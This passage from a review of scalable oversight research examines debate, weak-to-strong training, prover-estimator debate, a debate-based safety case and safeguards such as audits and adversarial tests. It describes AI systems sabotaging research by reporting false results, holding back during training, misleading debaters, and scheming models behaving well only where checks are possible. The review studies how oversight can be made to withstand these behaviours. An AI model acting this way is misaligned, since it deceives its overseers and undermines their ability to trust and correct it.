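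Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including debate and weak-to-strong training, against seven general ways they could fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the failures are common to several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and covers the techniques used side by side.

Lang and colleagues use debate and weak-to-strong training in sequence, which is less protective. Weak-to-strong training can tolerate a fair number of bad labels if the errors look random to the student. Errors from misleading or mistaken debates will not look random to the student, because the same model wrote the debates. When debate fails, it therefore produces the kind of label errors that weak-to-strong training handles worst.

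### Arguments that neither copy can refute

A debate can also fail when an honest debater knows that the opponent's argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) study this problem in debates that divide a claim into smaller ones. In their example, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the first system traces through the function, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is running. A person can check this without understanding the whole program.

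Debate fails if the dishonest side divides an easy question into very hard ones. The honest side may be sure that a flaw exists but lack the computing power to find it. This problem also arose in earlier experiments that weren't designed to produce it.

Their solution changes what the second debater does. The first debater, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover then has to choose one and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover can't show that any probability is unreasonable, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average with about as much computation as the prover uses.

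The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent steps that must all be true. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 82% likely, but if each is 95% likely, it is only 36% likely. An estimator could reverse the verdict by lowering each probability by four points, a change so small that a judge could hardly object to it. The proof therefore guarantees a win for the honest prover only when the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. For example, a programmer could supply so many tests that doubts about any single one don't matter. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

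An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each step given the other steps. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each step on its own.

Lang and colleagues' debates offer no such guarantee, and a copy may leave a tangled false argument unanswered because it can't untangle it. One could ask the opposing copy to give a probability for each claim as well as a rebuttal, and show Qwen-7B the probabilities. That might help when the model gives a claim a low probability but can't refute it. It wouldn't help when both copies share a false belief, since the opposing copy would give the false claim a high probability.

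### What a safety case based on debate would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would train the system through debate and would have to defend four claims:

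- Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
- A system that plays this well is honest except in a small share of cases.
- Continued training after release keeps that share small.
- The setting can tolerate this many errors.

The first claim fails if the system holds back during training, because training can't reinforce behaviour the system never shows. Buhl and colleagues call evidence against this an exploration guarantee, and say that nobody yet knows how to obtain one robustly. One of their ideas is to use a trusted model to estimate how much reward was available, then check whether the system fell short. Their argument also requires human judgments that are reliable enough on the final questions and a form of debate without obfuscated arguments, for which they rely on the prover-estimator protocol. They do not think anyone can make a strong case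 on this basis today.

Lang and colleagues' method could support very little of such a case. Its debaters never train on the outcome of a debate, so the first two claims don't apply to them, and they have no incentive to be honest. The student trains only once, whereas Buhl and colleagues need training to continue so that errors stay rare as the questions change. The method does test a small version of the assumption about the judge, that a weak reader's verdicts are accurate enough to learn from.

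*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this style of safety case more generally. In the industries that AI researchers took the idea from, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI versions mostly try to justify a system that already exists. By that standard, before training anything, developers should defend their decision to have the supervised model write what its supervisor reads.

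### Safeguards and what each one catches

Several checks would fit into Lang and colleagues' method without changing its basic design. They catch different problems, and most need at least some true labels.

| Safeguard | Honest shared mistakes | Debaters that mislead only on unlabelled questions | True labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accuracy separately where the strong model errs | Measures them | Misses them | Yes |
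| Use debaters from another model family | Reduces them | Removes the student's influence, but not the other model's | No |
| Audit a sample of the new questions | Finds them if common | Finds them if common | For the sample |
| Compare labels with and without transcripts | Shows where to look | Shows where to look | No |
| Train some debaters to mislead | Misses them | Estimates the possible damage | Yes |

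The easiest option is to report label accuracy separately for the questions the strong model gets wrong. Lang and colleagues had true labels for the second half of their data, and their ceiling model got 6.6% of SciQ test questions wrong. At that rate, a full half of 10,000 items would include about 660 questions on which to compare the labels with and without debate. The standard error of an accuracy on 660 questions is at most two points, so a fall of ten points would be easy to see and a fall from 80% to 35% would be unmistakable. Accuracy is worth reporting both for the questions Qwen-14B gets wrong before any training, since these mistakes are likely to enter the debates, and for those it still gets wrong after training on true labels.

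Using debaters from another model family would stop the labels from depending on the model they train. For example, Llama models could write the debates and Qwen-7B could read them, and Qwen-14B would train on the resulting labels. The Llama debaters wouldn't share mistakes peculiar to Qwen, so they could argue against them. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of different developers' models are becoming more alike as models improve, which suggests that this approach will help less over time. Another drawback is that the labels would no longer contain anything that only Qwen-14B has learned.

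One could instead have a Qwen model debate a Llama model, so each could challenge the other's false beliefs. Qwen-7B might favour the Qwen debater, as the judges in Goel and colleagues' study favoured models like themselves. Assigning the sides at random would keep this preference from biasing the labels overall, but they would still be noisier.

An audit checks a sample of the new labels by a slower, more reliable method, such as asking experts. The sample has to come from the questions that need labels, and it should be chosen at random after the debates are finished so that the debaters can't know which questions it will include. Audits are good at finding widespread failures but poor at finding narrow ones. In the example with 20 sabotaged questions, an audit of 200 labels would find about 25 errors on average, compared with 22 if nothing were wrong. That difference is smaller than the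 four or five errors by which the count varies by chance. Detecting it reliably would take around 3,000 audited labels, more than the example contains. If people already know which topics a model might have a stake in, they should audit those topics more heavily.

The check that Elasky and colleagues recommend before labelling catches useless debates and readers that repeat claims without testing them, but it gives little evidence of whether a debater will behave differently later.

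Comparing labels with and without transcripts takes little extra work, because the plain weak model already exists as a baseline. In the first invented example, agreement between the labels and the strong model's own answers rises from 74% to 92% when the weak model reads debates. Anyone can measure this rise without knowing the true answers, but it would look the same whether the debates informed the weak model or misled it. The comparison is more useful for choosing which labels to audit. In that example, debate must change at least 180 labels, 135 from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. If it changes no others, a person who checks only the changed labels will find that a quarter of them got worse, and that the strong model was wrong on all the questions where they did. A random sample of the same size would contain far fewer labels that debate made worse.

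Leike suggested a broader set of consistency checks. A model should give consistent answers when someone asks the same question in different ways, and its behaviour should match its explanations. The more checks there are, the more capable a model has to be to lie without contradicting itself. These checks are harder to apply to debates with assigned sides, because the prompts tell the two copies to contradict each other. Researchers could still apply them to the strong model's direct answers, or to factual claims that both sides of a debate accept.

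Only the last safeguard, using debaters trained to mislead, tests the risk that Lang and colleagues raise when they call the strong model untrustworthy. Ansh Radhakrishnan proposed evaluating every oversight method in two settings. The first assumes that the strongest models are not scheming, or deliberately working against their evaluators. Researchers withhold the true labels and measure the method's accuracy, much as Lang and colleagues did. The second assumes that the models are scheming in the most harmful way possible. One team prepares copies of the model that try to undermine the method, and another team must show that the method still works when using those copies.

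Radhakrishnan thought this test might be too harsh on some weak-to-strong methods. To test methods that read a model's internal activity, the opposing team would need to be able to alter that activity, probably more freely than a real scheming model could. He was also unsure how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong training works on scheming models, though he did not think this was fatal. One commenter on his post expected some scalable oversight techniques to pass the test, but no weak-to-strong ones.

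He also recommended testing in fields that are as hard as the ones people care about but easier to check, and suggested that designing secure cryptography might be as hard as AI safety research. In such a field, a judge could learn how far to trust a strong model's arguments. But he noted that a scheming model could probably tell the two fields apart and behave well only in the one that people can check.

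A first version of the adversarial test would be simple to run on Lang and colleagues' datasets. Ordinary Qwen-14B debaters would write the debates for the first half, and copies trained to mislead would write those for the second, with Qwen-7B and the rest of the method unchanged. If the resulting student scored below the 91.5% that plain training reached on SciQ, reading the debates would have been worse than ignoring them, and the shortfall would measure how much the method depends on the debaters' good behaviour.
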